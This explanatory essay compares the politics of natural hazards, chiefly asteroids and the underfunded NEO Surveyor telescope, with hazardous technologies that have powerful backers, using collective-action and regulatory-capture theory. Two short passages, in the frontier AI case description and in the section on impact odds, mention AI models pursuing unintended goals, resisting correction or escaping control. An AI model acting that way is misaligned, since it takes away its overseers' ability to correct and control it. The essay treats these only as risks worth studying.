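# Natural hazards that no one profits from and hazardous technologies with powerful backers: the politics of restraint

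## How does a hazard that nobody profits from differ from one that comes with a product?

The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, a glossary from the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR), defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt a society or degrade the environment. It classifies hazards by origin. Natural hazards come mainly from natural processes, while anthropogenic hazards come mainly from human activities and choices. This classification does not show whether anyone gains from whatever creates the danger.

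An exogenous hazard is a danger that arises without human action, such as an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption. A produced hazard is a danger from an activity that also benefits someone, such as running a reactor or training an AI model. A leaking waste dump whose owner went bankrupt decades ago is human-made, but it is not a produced hazard in this sense because nobody earns anything from it now. Nobody has a reason to keep it leaking, though whoever might have to pay for the clean-up may well oppose it.

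Sociologists had already distinguished natural hazards from those that people create. Anthony Giddens, in an interview with the website Edge, said that people worried for centuries about famines, floods and bad harvests, and that only in the last fifty years or so did they begin to worry more about what they had done to nature. He called this a move from external to manufactured risk. Ulrich Beck, in *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties*, held that controversy now arises over dangers that depend on human decisions and that individuals cannot opt out of, and no longer over natural disasters. Both distinguish hazards by whether humans cause them. The contrast between exogenous and produced hazards also depends on whether anyone benefits.

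### Four cases

Near-Earth objects (NEOs) are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. A collision with one could flatten a region or, if the object were large enough, wreck harvests worldwide. No human activity creates this hazard, so nobody profits from creating it. Astronomers build careers on asteroids and a few companies hope to mine them, but neither group needs one to hit the Earth. Armed forces have little use for the hazard either. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that an asteroid would make a poor weapon because it works only once, harms friend and foe alike, and approaches slowly and visibly, so an enemy could push it away. A collision would harm the people living where the object landed or, if it were large enough, everybody.

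Nuclear technology releases energy from the nuclei of atoms, for electricity or for bombs. A reactor accident can scatter radioactive material across borders, as the one at Chernobyl did in 1986. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and some of the materials and skills used for nuclear power can also be used for weapons. The technology benefits utilities, reactor builders, their workers, towns that depend on a plant's taxes, customers who use the power, and governments that want a deterrent. Those who would bear the harm include people downwind, who may never have used the plant's electricity, and future generations. UNDRR lists nuclear radiation among technological hazards but excludes armed conflict from its definition of a hazard, so nuclear war doesn't count as one. Explaining who defends the technology, and why, requires looking at both its civilian and military uses.

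Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as altering bacteria to make insulin. The disputed experiments make pathogens more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. In the best-known examples, which became public in 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. Researchers who do such work want to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. They gain publications, grants and standing, their institutions gain funding, and the public may gain an early warning or a better vaccine. But an infected laboratory worker, or someone else who copied the method, could start a pandemic, and most of its victims would never have heard of the laboratory.

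Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can write prose, program computers, analyse data and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The dangers are that users might use a model to break into computer systems or design a weapon, and that the models themselves might pursue goals their developers never intended and resist correction. Developers gain revenue, investors expect returns, chip makers and data-centre owners gain a very large customer, users gain a tool, and governments hope for economic and military advantage. The harm could reach people who never used the product, and in the worst outcomes researchers describe, it would reach everyone, including the developers.

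### How often asteroids hit, and how far ahead astronomers can see them coming

Small asteroid impacts are common, and large ones are very rare. The figures below come from *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

| Diameter | Average interval between impacts | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Likely damage |
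|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 80–180 years | 2 | Fireball, shockwave, minor damage |
| 50 m | 1,500 years | 10 | Local, like that of the largest existing thermonuclear weapon |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | about 500 | Regional or national destruction |
| 300–500 m | at least 64,000–130,000 years | up to 10,000 | Continental destruction |
| 1 km | 520,000 years | 80,000 | Global effects, many millions dead |
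| 10 km | 120 million years | 80 million | Extinction of the human species |

The intervals are averages, so a long quiet spell does not make a hit more likely. The damage depends on what the object consists of and how fast it travels, as well as its size. The same report gives the minimum energy of a 140-metre object as over 60 megatons, which is far below the figure in its own table but still more than the energy of the most powerful bomb ever tested. According to a NASA estimate cited in the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), such an impact would cause more than 10,000 casualties, averaged over all possible impact locations on Earth. That average combines many impacts in empty ocean with a few near cities. Distance would not protect people from a 1-kilometre object, which could change the climate enough to make crops fail around the world for several years. The much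 smaller 20-metre object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 injured more than 1,600 people, mostly through broken glass.

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated five million near-Earth objects over 150 years and found that three struck the Earth, which is 4 chances in a billion per object per year. Multiplied by an estimated 22,800 real objects of 140 metres or more, this gives about 9 chances in 100,000 per year, or one impact in some 11,000 years. Other recent studies arrive at 4 in 100,000. The disagreement is milder than it looks, since one fewer hit in the simulation would have lowered the result to 6 in 100,000. Over a lifetime of 71 years, the two estimates amount to roughly one chance in 150 and one in 350. The paper points out that this exceeds a person's chance of being struck by lightning,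 but it is comparing an impact anywhere on the planet with a strike on one particular individual. The comparison therefore shows how likely an impact is during a person's lifetime, and very little about how likely that person is to die in one.

Astronomers can predict asteroid impacts decades ahead, unlike most other natural disasters, provided they have found the object. They can calculate how the gravity of the Sun and planets shapes an asteroid's path, but they are uncertain of its starting point. They use a new object's first observed positions to compute the most likely orbit and a range of slightly different orbits that also fit the observations. The monitoring software described in *NASA’s Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (2021), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, samples thousands of points from that range and searches for orbits that would end in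 a collision. Further observations narrow the range. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports that radar and telescope measurements of the asteroid Apophis together cut the uncertainty in its position during its close pass by the Earth in 2029 from hundreds of kilometres to a few, and in 2021 helped rule out a collision in 2068. Another object, 2024 YR4, is about 60 metres across and made headlines in early 2025. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 ruled out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

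Astronomers cannot foresee every impact. A spinning asteroid absorbs sunlight and gives it off again as heat, which pushes the asteroid very slightly, and the effect adds up over decades. A close pass by a planet magnifies small errors in the predicted path. Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues (2023) explain in *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* that after a few centuries, astronomers may no longer know where along its orbit an object will be. Surveys have found about 95 percent of the kilometre-sized NEOs. Over the next hundred years, none of those found threatens the Earth, and JPL knows of no significant threat from any catalogued object. But by mid-2023 surveys had found only an estimated 38 to 55 percent of 140-metre objects, and a large comet from the outer solar system could still appear with a few months' warning.

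In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, the astronomer Clark Chapman (1998) compared the risk from undiscovered asteroids and comets to a lottery whose odds are well known. No such calculation exists for a laboratory leak or an AI model that escapes control. Those odds depend on how many laboratories do the risky work next year, how careful they are, what a company decides to train and how much testing it does first. People can change them by acting differently, but they cannot change the odds of an asteroid impact until they have a spacecraft ready.

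### Paying for protection and restraining an activity

Suppose astronomers find a 150-metre asteroid that will strike in thirty years. Their search did not affect its path. Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* points out that an object will either hit in a given period or it won't, and that finding it creates the chance to act. Acting is a matter of engineering and money. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, and shortened the moon's orbit by about 33 minutes. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) gives Dimorphos's diameter as 151 metres, and Nugent and colleagues think it plausible that a similar mission could turn away an object of that size, given years to decades of notice. The political task is therefore to persuade someone to pay for telescopes, a spacecraft and evacuation plans, which are together called planetary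 defense. Opponents may say that it costs too much or that the money would do more good elsewhere, but none of them will defend the asteroid itself.

Reducing a hazard that comes with a product means persuading a person or organization to stop, slow down or spend on safety, and whoever agrees loses something. If a government closes a reactor, the utility loses revenue, the staff lose their jobs and the town loses its tax base. If a funding agency halts a line of virus research, a laboratory may lose years of work. The public can lose too, since the reactor's replacement may burn coal and the halted research might have led to a vaccine. People therefore resist restraint to protect their income or because they think the activity does more good than harm, and often for both reasons. Protection against asteroids also costs money, but a firm or laboratory that pays for safety may have rivals that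 don't.

The two tasks also differ in how much cooperation they need between countries. The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods, which protect everyone whether or not they paid, by what it takes to supply them. In his scheme, as summarized in AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good*, asteroid defense depends on the "single best effort", so one country with a good enough spacecraft can protect all the others. Nuclear non-proliferation depends on "mutual restraint", which means countries must not do something that many of them have strong reasons to do, and one unwilling state can be enough to undo a ban.

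Even when nobody profits from a hazard, people can still profit from protecting against it. In 1998, Chapman wondered whether the response to the impact hazard would follow public concern or the interests of those who stood to gain from large scientific or military projects.

### A scale with two ends

Exogenous and produced hazards can be pictured as the ends of a scale, and few hazards sit as close to the exogenous end as asteroids. UNDRR calls hazards that combine natural and human causes "socionatural". A solar storm begins on the Sun, but it does its damage through power grids and satellites that people built and companies run. A natural pandemic starts with a virus nobody made, but the live-animal trade and crowded farms give that virus more chances to reach humans. Developers raise the toll of floods caused by rain when they sell houses on flood plains. The Fukushima accident of 2011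 sits closer to the produced end because, although a tsunami set it off, a company had built the reactors on that coast and was selling their power.

Those who draw the contrast expect a hazard's place on this scale to matter in five ways. First, a produced hazard, unlike an exogenous one, should have a constituency to lobby for it, meaning an organised group with a lasting stake in the activity and the means to defend it. Second, an exogenous hazard may be at a disadvantage in funding, because without a constituency it also has nobody to press for a budget. Third, people may resent a risk that somebody imposed on them for gain more than a natural one. Fourth, the burden of proof, the rule that settles who must produce evidence and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, could shift, because a company has reason to insist that critics prove the harm before it changes anything. Fifth,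 restraint should be harder where someone would lose money, knowledge or military strength by stopping, unless those who stand to lose get something in return or come to see limits as being in their own interest.

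## Why do small groups with much at stake often beat large groups with little?

The idea that a produced hazard will have better organised defenders than an exogenous one rests on a theory that economists and political scientists developed from the 1960s onwards. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that, contrary to what social scientists had long assumed, people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on what they want. Members who contribute give up their own time or money, but the benefit goes to every member, including those who contributed nothing. In a large group, one person's contribution also makes almost no difference to the result. Each member therefore does better to leave the work to others, so nobody does it.

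Small groups can avoid this problem. Suppose a goal costs C and is worth V to the group as a whole, and one member would receive a fraction F of that value. That member gains by paying the whole cost alone if F is greater than C/V. In a group of five equal members, F is one fifth, so any of them would pay for a goal worth more than five times its cost. In a group of a million, the goal would have to be worth more than a million times its cost. Even a small group tends to do less than would be best for it, because the member who pays considers only their own share of the benefit. When one member has much more at stake than the rest, that member usually pays most of the cost and the others little or nothing. Olson thought this might explain why large countries carry so much of the burden of NATO and the United Nations.

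Large groups sometimes organise, but in Olson's account they need compulsion or some benefit that only members receive. American farmers who joined the Farm Bureau got priority access to farming advisers partly funded by the government. The bureau's membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, although Olson judged that it was winning more for farmers in those years. He blamed a backlash that limited the advisers' work for members. Farm incomes were also poor for much of that period, which must have made the dues harder to pay, so the case is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. Businesses need such inducements less because most industries contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations Olson cites in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

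### A safety rule and a telescope

In a hypothetical example, a safety rule would cost each of five firms $200 million and save each of 300 million people $10. The firms would lose $1 billion in total and the public would gain $3 billion, so the country would be $2 billion better off.

One of the firms considers spending $1 million on lobbying against the rule. It has $200 million at stake, so it gains if the money lowers the rule's chance of passing by more than half a percentage point. If all five firms split the cost, the threshold drops to a tenth of a point, because together they have $1 billion at stake. Some lobbying that no single firm would pay for is therefore worth doing through a trade association.

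A citizen can gain at most $10 from the rule, so one who spends $20 campaigning for it loses money even if the $20 turns certain defeat into certain victory. Spending a dollar pays only if it raises the chance of victory by more than ten percentage points. A dollar from every citizen would raise $300 million, 60 times what the firms would spend at $1 million each, but each citizen does better by keeping the dollar.

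The same problem can arise with only two people on the larger side. In a model from the lecture slides *Who Can Organize Resources*, one wealthy homeowner opposes affordable housing and two poorer citizens want it. The homeowner cares more about the outcome than either citizen, but less than both combined. Each person may hire one lobbyist, and the chance of getting the housing equals the share of lobbyists who argue for it. When lobbyists are cheap, all three hire one and the chance is two in three. At a moderate price, one citizen relies on the other to hire a lobbyist, and the chance falls to one in two. At a high price, only the homeowner hires one, and the chance falls to zero. At some of these high prices, the two citizens would still be better off if both hired lobbyists.

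A space telescope that searches for asteroids might cost $1.6 billion, about the price of NASA's long-delayed NEO Surveyor, or about $5 per American. Suppose the reduced danger is worth $10 to each of them, another invented figure. Nobody has $200 million to lose from the telescope, and a taxpayer who managed to stop it would save only $5, so no one sets up a group to fight it. But no citizen gains from spending $20 to campaign for it either. The exceptions are the people who would build and use it. A contractor who expects $50 million in profit gains from spending $1 million on lobbying if that raises the odds of the project by more than two percentage points. But an equally profitable contract for a weather satellite would suit that contractor just as well.

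### From lobbying to regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler applied this reasoning to government and argued that industries usually obtain regulation, which mainly serves their interests. Voters have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a few dollars, while an industry can offer a political party votes, money and jobs. Industries often prefer rules that exclude rivals over a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter to take a share of the subsidy. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

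Stigler tested the argument on truck weight limits across the American states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat to the railways, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on which occupations won licensing laws and when, gave weaker results, and more than half of its estimates were not statistically significant. The article nevertheless became the standard reference for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

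Stigler wrote mostly about rules that industries wanted, but a company that runs reactors or trains AI models may prefer no rule at all. Peter Kahn argued in *The Politics of Unregulation* (1990) that Stigler's theory covers this case equally well. It predicts that small groups will be strong whether they are trying to obtain a law or block one. Kahn complained that economists had nonetheless used the theory almost entirely as a case against government action.

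Sam Peltzman extended Stigler's theory in 1976. In his version, politicians try to win as many votes as possible. The industry therefore gets a disproportionate share of the benefits, but seldom all of them, because consumers vote too. In *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation* (1981), Barry Weingast thought this model suited agencies that oversee one industry, such as airlines, better than agencies that protect workers or the environment across many industries. If he was right, the model should fit a nuclear regulator fairly well.

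Fifty years after Stigler's article, Peltzman revised the theory again in an essay for ProMarket (2021), distinguishing how regulation is created from how it operates. Industries often resist new rules, as they resisted the American consumer, labour and environmental reforms of the twentieth century, but once an agency exists they usually play a prominent part in its work. Safety rules can also help the firms that opposed them. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives Peltzman's example of drug testing, which large established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators.

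### Wilson's four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whom they burden and whom they benefit, most fully in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book on nine American regulatory programmes. The table below pairs his names for these types of policy with the hazards discussed here.

| | Benefits fall on a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as when a rule helps one industry at another's expense | Entrepreneurial politics: reactor safety rules, limits on pathogen research, most AI safety rules |
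| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: a tax loophole for one industry | Majoritarian politics: asteroid surveys |

An asteroid survey fits majoritarian politics because all taxpayers fund it and everyone at risk from an impact benefits. But it leans towards client politics because its builders gain far more than anyone else.

Reactor safety rules protect many people downwind and put the immediate cost on a few utilities and reactor builders. This is a case of entrepreneurial politics, in which someone has to mobilise the many who benefit against the few who pay. But if a utility can pass the cost on to its customers, the cost is spread among them and the utility has less reason to fight the rules.

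Limits on pathogen research protect nearly everyone and burden a small number of laboratories. The scientists stand to lose mostly careers and knowledge, and much less money is involved than in the nuclear case. They still count as a concentrated interest under the theory, because each has a lot at stake and they all know one another.

AI rules are the hardest to classify. A requirement to test the most capable models costs a handful of developers money and protects the public, so it is again entrepreneurial politics. A licence that only large developers can afford might protect them from competitors, which would make it client politics. If film studios or newspapers demand payment for the material used to train models, both sides are organised, and the result is interest-group politics.

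Part of the difficulty is that no one yet knows who will bear the costs of advanced AI. James DeLong (1982) reports in *Models of Regulation* that the legal scholar Peter Schuck raised this kind of problem with Wilson's scheme soon after the book came out. The textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* also objects to the scheme, arguing that politics itself helps decide where costs fall, so analysts should instead ask which groups are organised. Its example of an unorganised group is the future victims of gun violence, who do not yet know who they are. The same is true of the future victims of a reactor accident, a laboratory leak or an asteroid.

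### How well does the theory hold up?

Wilson meant the scheme partly as a criticism of capture theory. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to examine government agencies because he thought such theories were misguided. DeLong reports that Wilson concluded that capture was much too simple an explanation, and doubted that any other single explanation would do better. Officials also followed the standards of their professions and ideas they had learned in college. Above all, they wanted to avoid a disaster. An official at the Food and Drug Administration feared approving another thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, more than delaying a medicine that might have saved lives. Such fear could make a regulator stricter than the industry would like. But Wilson had no particular plan for choosing the agencies, so his cases cannot show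 how often capture happens.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided that problem by choosing issues at random. They drew organisations from the lobbying reports that US law requires, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, sorted 2,221 advocates into 214 "sides" according to the outcome they wanted, and followed the issues for about four years.

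Money mattered less than Stigler's account suggests. According to Chicago Reference's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. In *“Lobbying and Policy Change” 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the weak effect of money largely to mixed alliances, since rich and poor groups often wanted the same thing. About 40 percent of the advocates were government officials.

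This is strong evidence against the simple claim that the richest lobby wins. It is weaker evidence against Olson, because the sample included only issues on which some organisation was already lobbying, and so left out any danger that nobody lobbies about. A review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes the study's argument that money at least secures a place in the contest, and that the concerns of the poor were missing from the agenda. The sample also probably undercounts disputes that agencies settle without Congress, as they often do with technical safety standards.

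Either side can have the advantage of defending existing policy. When a technology is new and has no rules, the developers have it, because they need only prevent a law from passing. Defending existing policy also takes less work. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found in a conference paper that supporters of the status quo did far less than their challengers. Once a strict law is in force, its supporters have the advantage and the industry has to campaign for change.

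Public attention can also weaken an industry's political influence. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got their way when few voters paid attention, because politicians relied on the managers' expertise and left details to working groups that the managers could dominate. When an issue became prominent, politicians had to worry about voters, and those advantages lost much of their value.

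Peltzman's ProMarket essay shows how fast a strong lobby can lose influence. In 1971 he was on the staff of a White House committee that wanted to let trucks and railways compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee to drop the plan because almost every member of Congress had truckers and a union branch at home. By 1975 Ford was president and made the same reform a top priority, and within about five years Congress had passed everything on the committee's list. The truckers still had a concentrated interest, but it was outweighed because inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and the government was losing billions on bankrupt railways.

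Diffuse interests also win more often than Olson's argument suggests. Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012), which covers consumer credit, medicines, farming and retailing in several countries, argues that organising a large, loosely connected group is a smaller problem than making its cause look legitimate. Such a group can gain legitimacy by allying with regulators and sympathetic firms around a story about the public good. Olson himself wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic organisations. This is a large exception here, because many people who campaign against nuclear power or dangerous research do so out of conviction and would not be put off by a poor expected return on their donations.

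People acting from conviction and people seeking profit can also support the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to shut. In *George J. Stigler's theory of economic regulation*, Yandle (2021) discussed the idea alongside Stigler's theory, which had displaced the older view that officials mainly serve the public. The alliance makes a rule easier for politicians to support, because one partner supplies a respectable reason and the other has a financial motive to keep pressing for it. For a hazardous technology, the bootlegger might be a large firm that can bear the cost of a rule better than its smaller rivals.

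A rule can be good even if the bootleggers who support it are after profit. In *Virtuous Capture*, Matthew Wansley (2015) points out that insurers want fewer accidents because they pay the claims, and that firms with safer products gain when standards rise. Wansley proposes creating such allies deliberately. A government that cannot pass a carbon tax could subsidise clean energy companies until they are strong enough to lobby for the tax. Established industries may fail to stop this, partly because their managers look only a few years ahead and partly because subsidies provoke less resistance than taxes.

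### What the theory predicts for each hazard

For asteroids, the theory predicts very little organised opposition but less funding than the danger would justify. It also predicts that the steadiest support will come from the people who build and use the instruments. Money will arrive in bursts, when a near miss or an energetic politician draws attention to the danger, and the countries with the most to lose will pay most of it. Generous, steady funding without pressure from builders or astronomers would count against the theory.

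If this theory is right, nuclear power should have defenders from the start, because utilities and reactor builders are few and each has a lot at stake. Safety rules should tighten after frightening accidents, when voters are watching, and shift in the industry's favour in quieter years, mostly through technical decisions that few outsiders follow. Strict rules adopted in a quiet period despite opposition from a united industry would be hard to explain with this theory.

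Pathogen research helps test whether money or concentrated interests matter more. Virologists are few and have a lot to lose, but they have far less money than a utility. If they can still delay or soften limits on their work, much of their influence must come from expertise and cohesion. Under the theory, they should have the most influence over definitions and procedures, and the least right after an accident or a public scandal.

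Frontier AI companies are few and very rich, and at first they face few rules aimed at their most capable models, so they should organise quickly and win many early fights. They will probably resist expensive requirements, but more readily accept those that burden smaller competitors more. Their advantage should shrink as AI becomes a national issue. Olson observed that a single industry is powerful on matters that mainly concern itself, but much less so on questions that divide the whole country, where it faces unions and other large organisations. If AI companies keep winning even on questions that most voters follow closely, both Olson's observation and Culpepper's account of public attention will need revising.

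## Why is a hazard that no group owns so often short of money?

The theory of concentrated interests predicts that protection against asteroids will have few enemies and too little money. The American asteroid survey, the largest in the world, fits that description fairly well. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across within ten years, and NASA reached that target with ground-based telescopes. In 2005 Congress set a much harder target in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90 percent of those 140 metres or more across by 2020. Many of these objects are small and dark, and telescopes that look for reflected sunlight easily miss them.

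*Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a National Research Council report, noted that no administration had requested extra money to meet the new target and Congress had not appropriated any, so NASA was paying for the search out of its existing budget. Astronomers had found 24 percent of the objects by September 2014 and about 45 percent by April 2025. These figures come from an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), which concluded that the survey had never had enough money to meet its deadline.

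The earlier programme succeeded even though no group owned the danger from kilometre-sized asteroids either. A programme without an owner can still succeed if existing telescopes can do the job cheaply. Funding became a problem when the job required a dedicated spacecraft.

### One full-time official

The same office had audited the programme in 2014 and found a single executive running a loose collection of research projects. It recommended a formal programme, and in 2016 NASA set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office. In May 2025 the new office had one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and by part-time staff whose hours added up to about three full-time jobs. Its budget was $135.5 million in fiscal year 2023. NASA's plan for planetary defense contained 42 tasks, and the auditors thought the office had too few people to oversee them.

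NASA's policy office drafted a study of the problem in July 2023 but never released it, because officials expected the science directorate and the agency's leaders to object. NASA closed the policy office in March 2025. The coordination office wrote its own proposal in September 2023, asking among other things for a deputy and a more senior post for its head. Managers discussed the proposal in March 2024 but had not acted on it by January 2025.

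The auditors also credited NASA with progress. Since 2014 it had more than tripled the number of known near-Earth asteroids, changed an asteroid's orbit, and written procedures for warning the government of a possible impact. It used those procedures for the asteroid 2024 YR4.

### How the telescope lost its money

NEO Surveyor is an infrared space telescope. Asteroids glow in the infrared because the Sun warms them, so the telescope can detect even dark ones. It can also search closer to the direction of the Sun than ground telescopes can. Amy Mainzer, who leads the project, told a House hearing in May 2025 that it would reach the 90 percent target 10 to 12 years after launch. NASA expects to need at least 30 years without it, according to *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025).

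The project had struggled for money from the start. Dreier (2020), in *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission*, complained that the project had spent more than five years in the first stage of design, as few if any other missions had. Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for planetary defense, but the auditors give a similar account. In fiscal 2021 NASA did not give the project the money it had requested.

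The largest cut came in March 2022, when NASA sent Congress its budget request for fiscal 2023. The table compares the spending NASA had planned a year earlier with what it now proposed, in millions of dollars. The figures come from the SpacePolicyOnline article *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*.

| Fiscal year | Earlier plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 174.2 | 39.9 |
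| 2024 | 184.0 | 75.0 |
| 2025 | 181.7 | 140.0 |
| 2026 | 128.1 | 200.0 |
| 2027 | no figure | 200.0 |
| Total | 668.0 | 654.9 |

Under the new plan, NASA would have spent nearly as much, but later, and launched in 2028 instead of 2026. Mainzer called the request "a complete shock" and said the project had no technical difficulties. NASA's deputy administrator, Pam Melroy, said only that the agency had to set priorities. The same request included nearly $8 billion for the science directorate, the most ever, but the directorate also had to pay for Europa Clipper, a mission to one of Jupiter's moons, and Mars Sample Return, which was to bring rocks back from Mars.

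In December 2022 Congress restored part of the money, ordering NASA to spend at least $90 million on the telescope in fiscal 2023. That was more than twice the request but about half of what the project had once expected, and too little to keep the 2026 launch date. SpaceNews reported that NASA had also taken back $33 million of the $143 million Congress provided for fiscal 2022 and spent it on other projects.

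Delay made the telescope more expensive. In May 2021 NASA expected its lifetime cost to be between $896 million and $991 million, but by November 2022 the estimate was $1.6 billion. SpaceNews reported $1.2 billion for the same review, which is less than the auditors' figure for building the telescope alone. Lori Glaze, then head of NASA's planetary science division, took responsibility for the increase, which she attributed to delays and budget cuts that her division had imposed. The auditors agree that a shortage of funds forced the change of plan. Some of the growth may reflect optimistic early estimates, which are common in space projects, but a project that stops and starts also has to pay its engineers for longer and renegotiate its contracts. When the team later put off work on the spacecraft to save money, the new contracts cost $136 million more than the old ones.

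### Where the budget stands in late 2026

By 2026 funding for the NEO Surveyor telescope was much more secure. In April the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's science budget for fiscal 2027 by 46 percent. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 science missions that the cut would probably end, not including NEO Surveyor. In May the House Appropriations Committee recommended $283.7 million to keep the telescope's launch on schedule (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*).

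The planetary defense mission was almost finished, as were two others on Dreier's list of survivors, the Dragonfly mission to Saturn's moon Titan and the Roman space telescope. Neither of those two protects people from hazards, so the first mission's survival doesn't necessarily mean that politicians had come to see planetary defense as too important to cut.

Congress has not settled the final figure and faces a funding deadline of December 11 (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Senate's draft, released on November 12, would give NASA science $7.43 billion, compared with $6 billion in the House version and $3.9 billion in the request (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Work on the spacecraft has continued, and in October NASA (2026) announced that the spacecraft's sunshade, its largest component,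 was ready. The plan in the spring was to launch in 2027, some months before the formal deadline of June 2028.

The next shortage may come after the telescope launches. Budget tables that NASA (2025) published with its fiscal 2026 request show planetary defense funding falling from $346.3 million to $81.0 million in one year once the telescope is built. Spending naturally falls when construction ends, but the auditors warned that NASA had set aside no money for any later planetary defense mission. Scientists have urged NASA to practise sending a spacecraft quickly to inspect a newly found object, and to test more ways of deflecting one.

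### Why nobody fought harder for it

Protection against asteroids is a public good, and the United States pays for most of it, as one would expect from Olson's theory. American politicians have little reason to consider how it benefits other countries.

No one can name the people whom a two-year delay in NEO Surveyor put at slightly greater risk. In 2022, only the people building the telescope and a few enthusiasts protested. JPL, which manages NEO Surveyor, had mixed interests. It also had leading roles in Europa Clipper and Mars Sample Return, so money moved from the telescope to those missions did not necessarily leave the laboratory.

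The benefits also arrive too late to help the politicians who fund the work. The 2005 law gave NASA fifteen years, so the deadline fell two presidents later. If the telescope launches in 2027, it will meet its detection target in the late 2030s. Even then, the most likely result is a catalogue of asteroids that will all miss Earth, and politicians would find it hard to campaign on that good news.

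These explanations are incomplete because they don't account for the programme's support in Congress. Members of both parties praised it, and Congress gave the telescope more money than the White House had requested. Most Americans also told pollsters that watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. The cuts came from inside NASA, where planetary defense competed with other programmes for money.

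NASA's science directorate exists mainly to explore. It relies heavily on ten-year surveys in which scientists agree on the most important questions in their field, and the planetary science survey left out planetary defense until 2022. Some planetary scientists did not regard searching for dangerous asteroids as science. The National Academies warned in 2019 that planetary defense was at a disadvantage when competing with exploration for money, and the auditors thought this had held it back for a decade. Although nobody lobbies for asteroids, the researchers who want samples from Mars are a small group with a great deal at stake, and they draw on the same budget. The previous section's theory fits this case only if "few enemies" allows for competitors who do not oppose the telescope but want something else more.

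### Voters reward relief more than preparation

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, tests whether voters give politicians a reason to prepare for disasters. For each American county, they combined records of disaster damage, federal disaster spending and votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used regressions to see whether the president's party did better in counties where the government had spent more, allowing for other influences on the vote.

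The president's party did gain votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra could detect no gain from spending on preparedness, such as work to protect buildings from floods, even though they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. If they are right, a president who wants to be re-elected gains more by paying for relief after a flood than by paying to reduce the damage beforehand.

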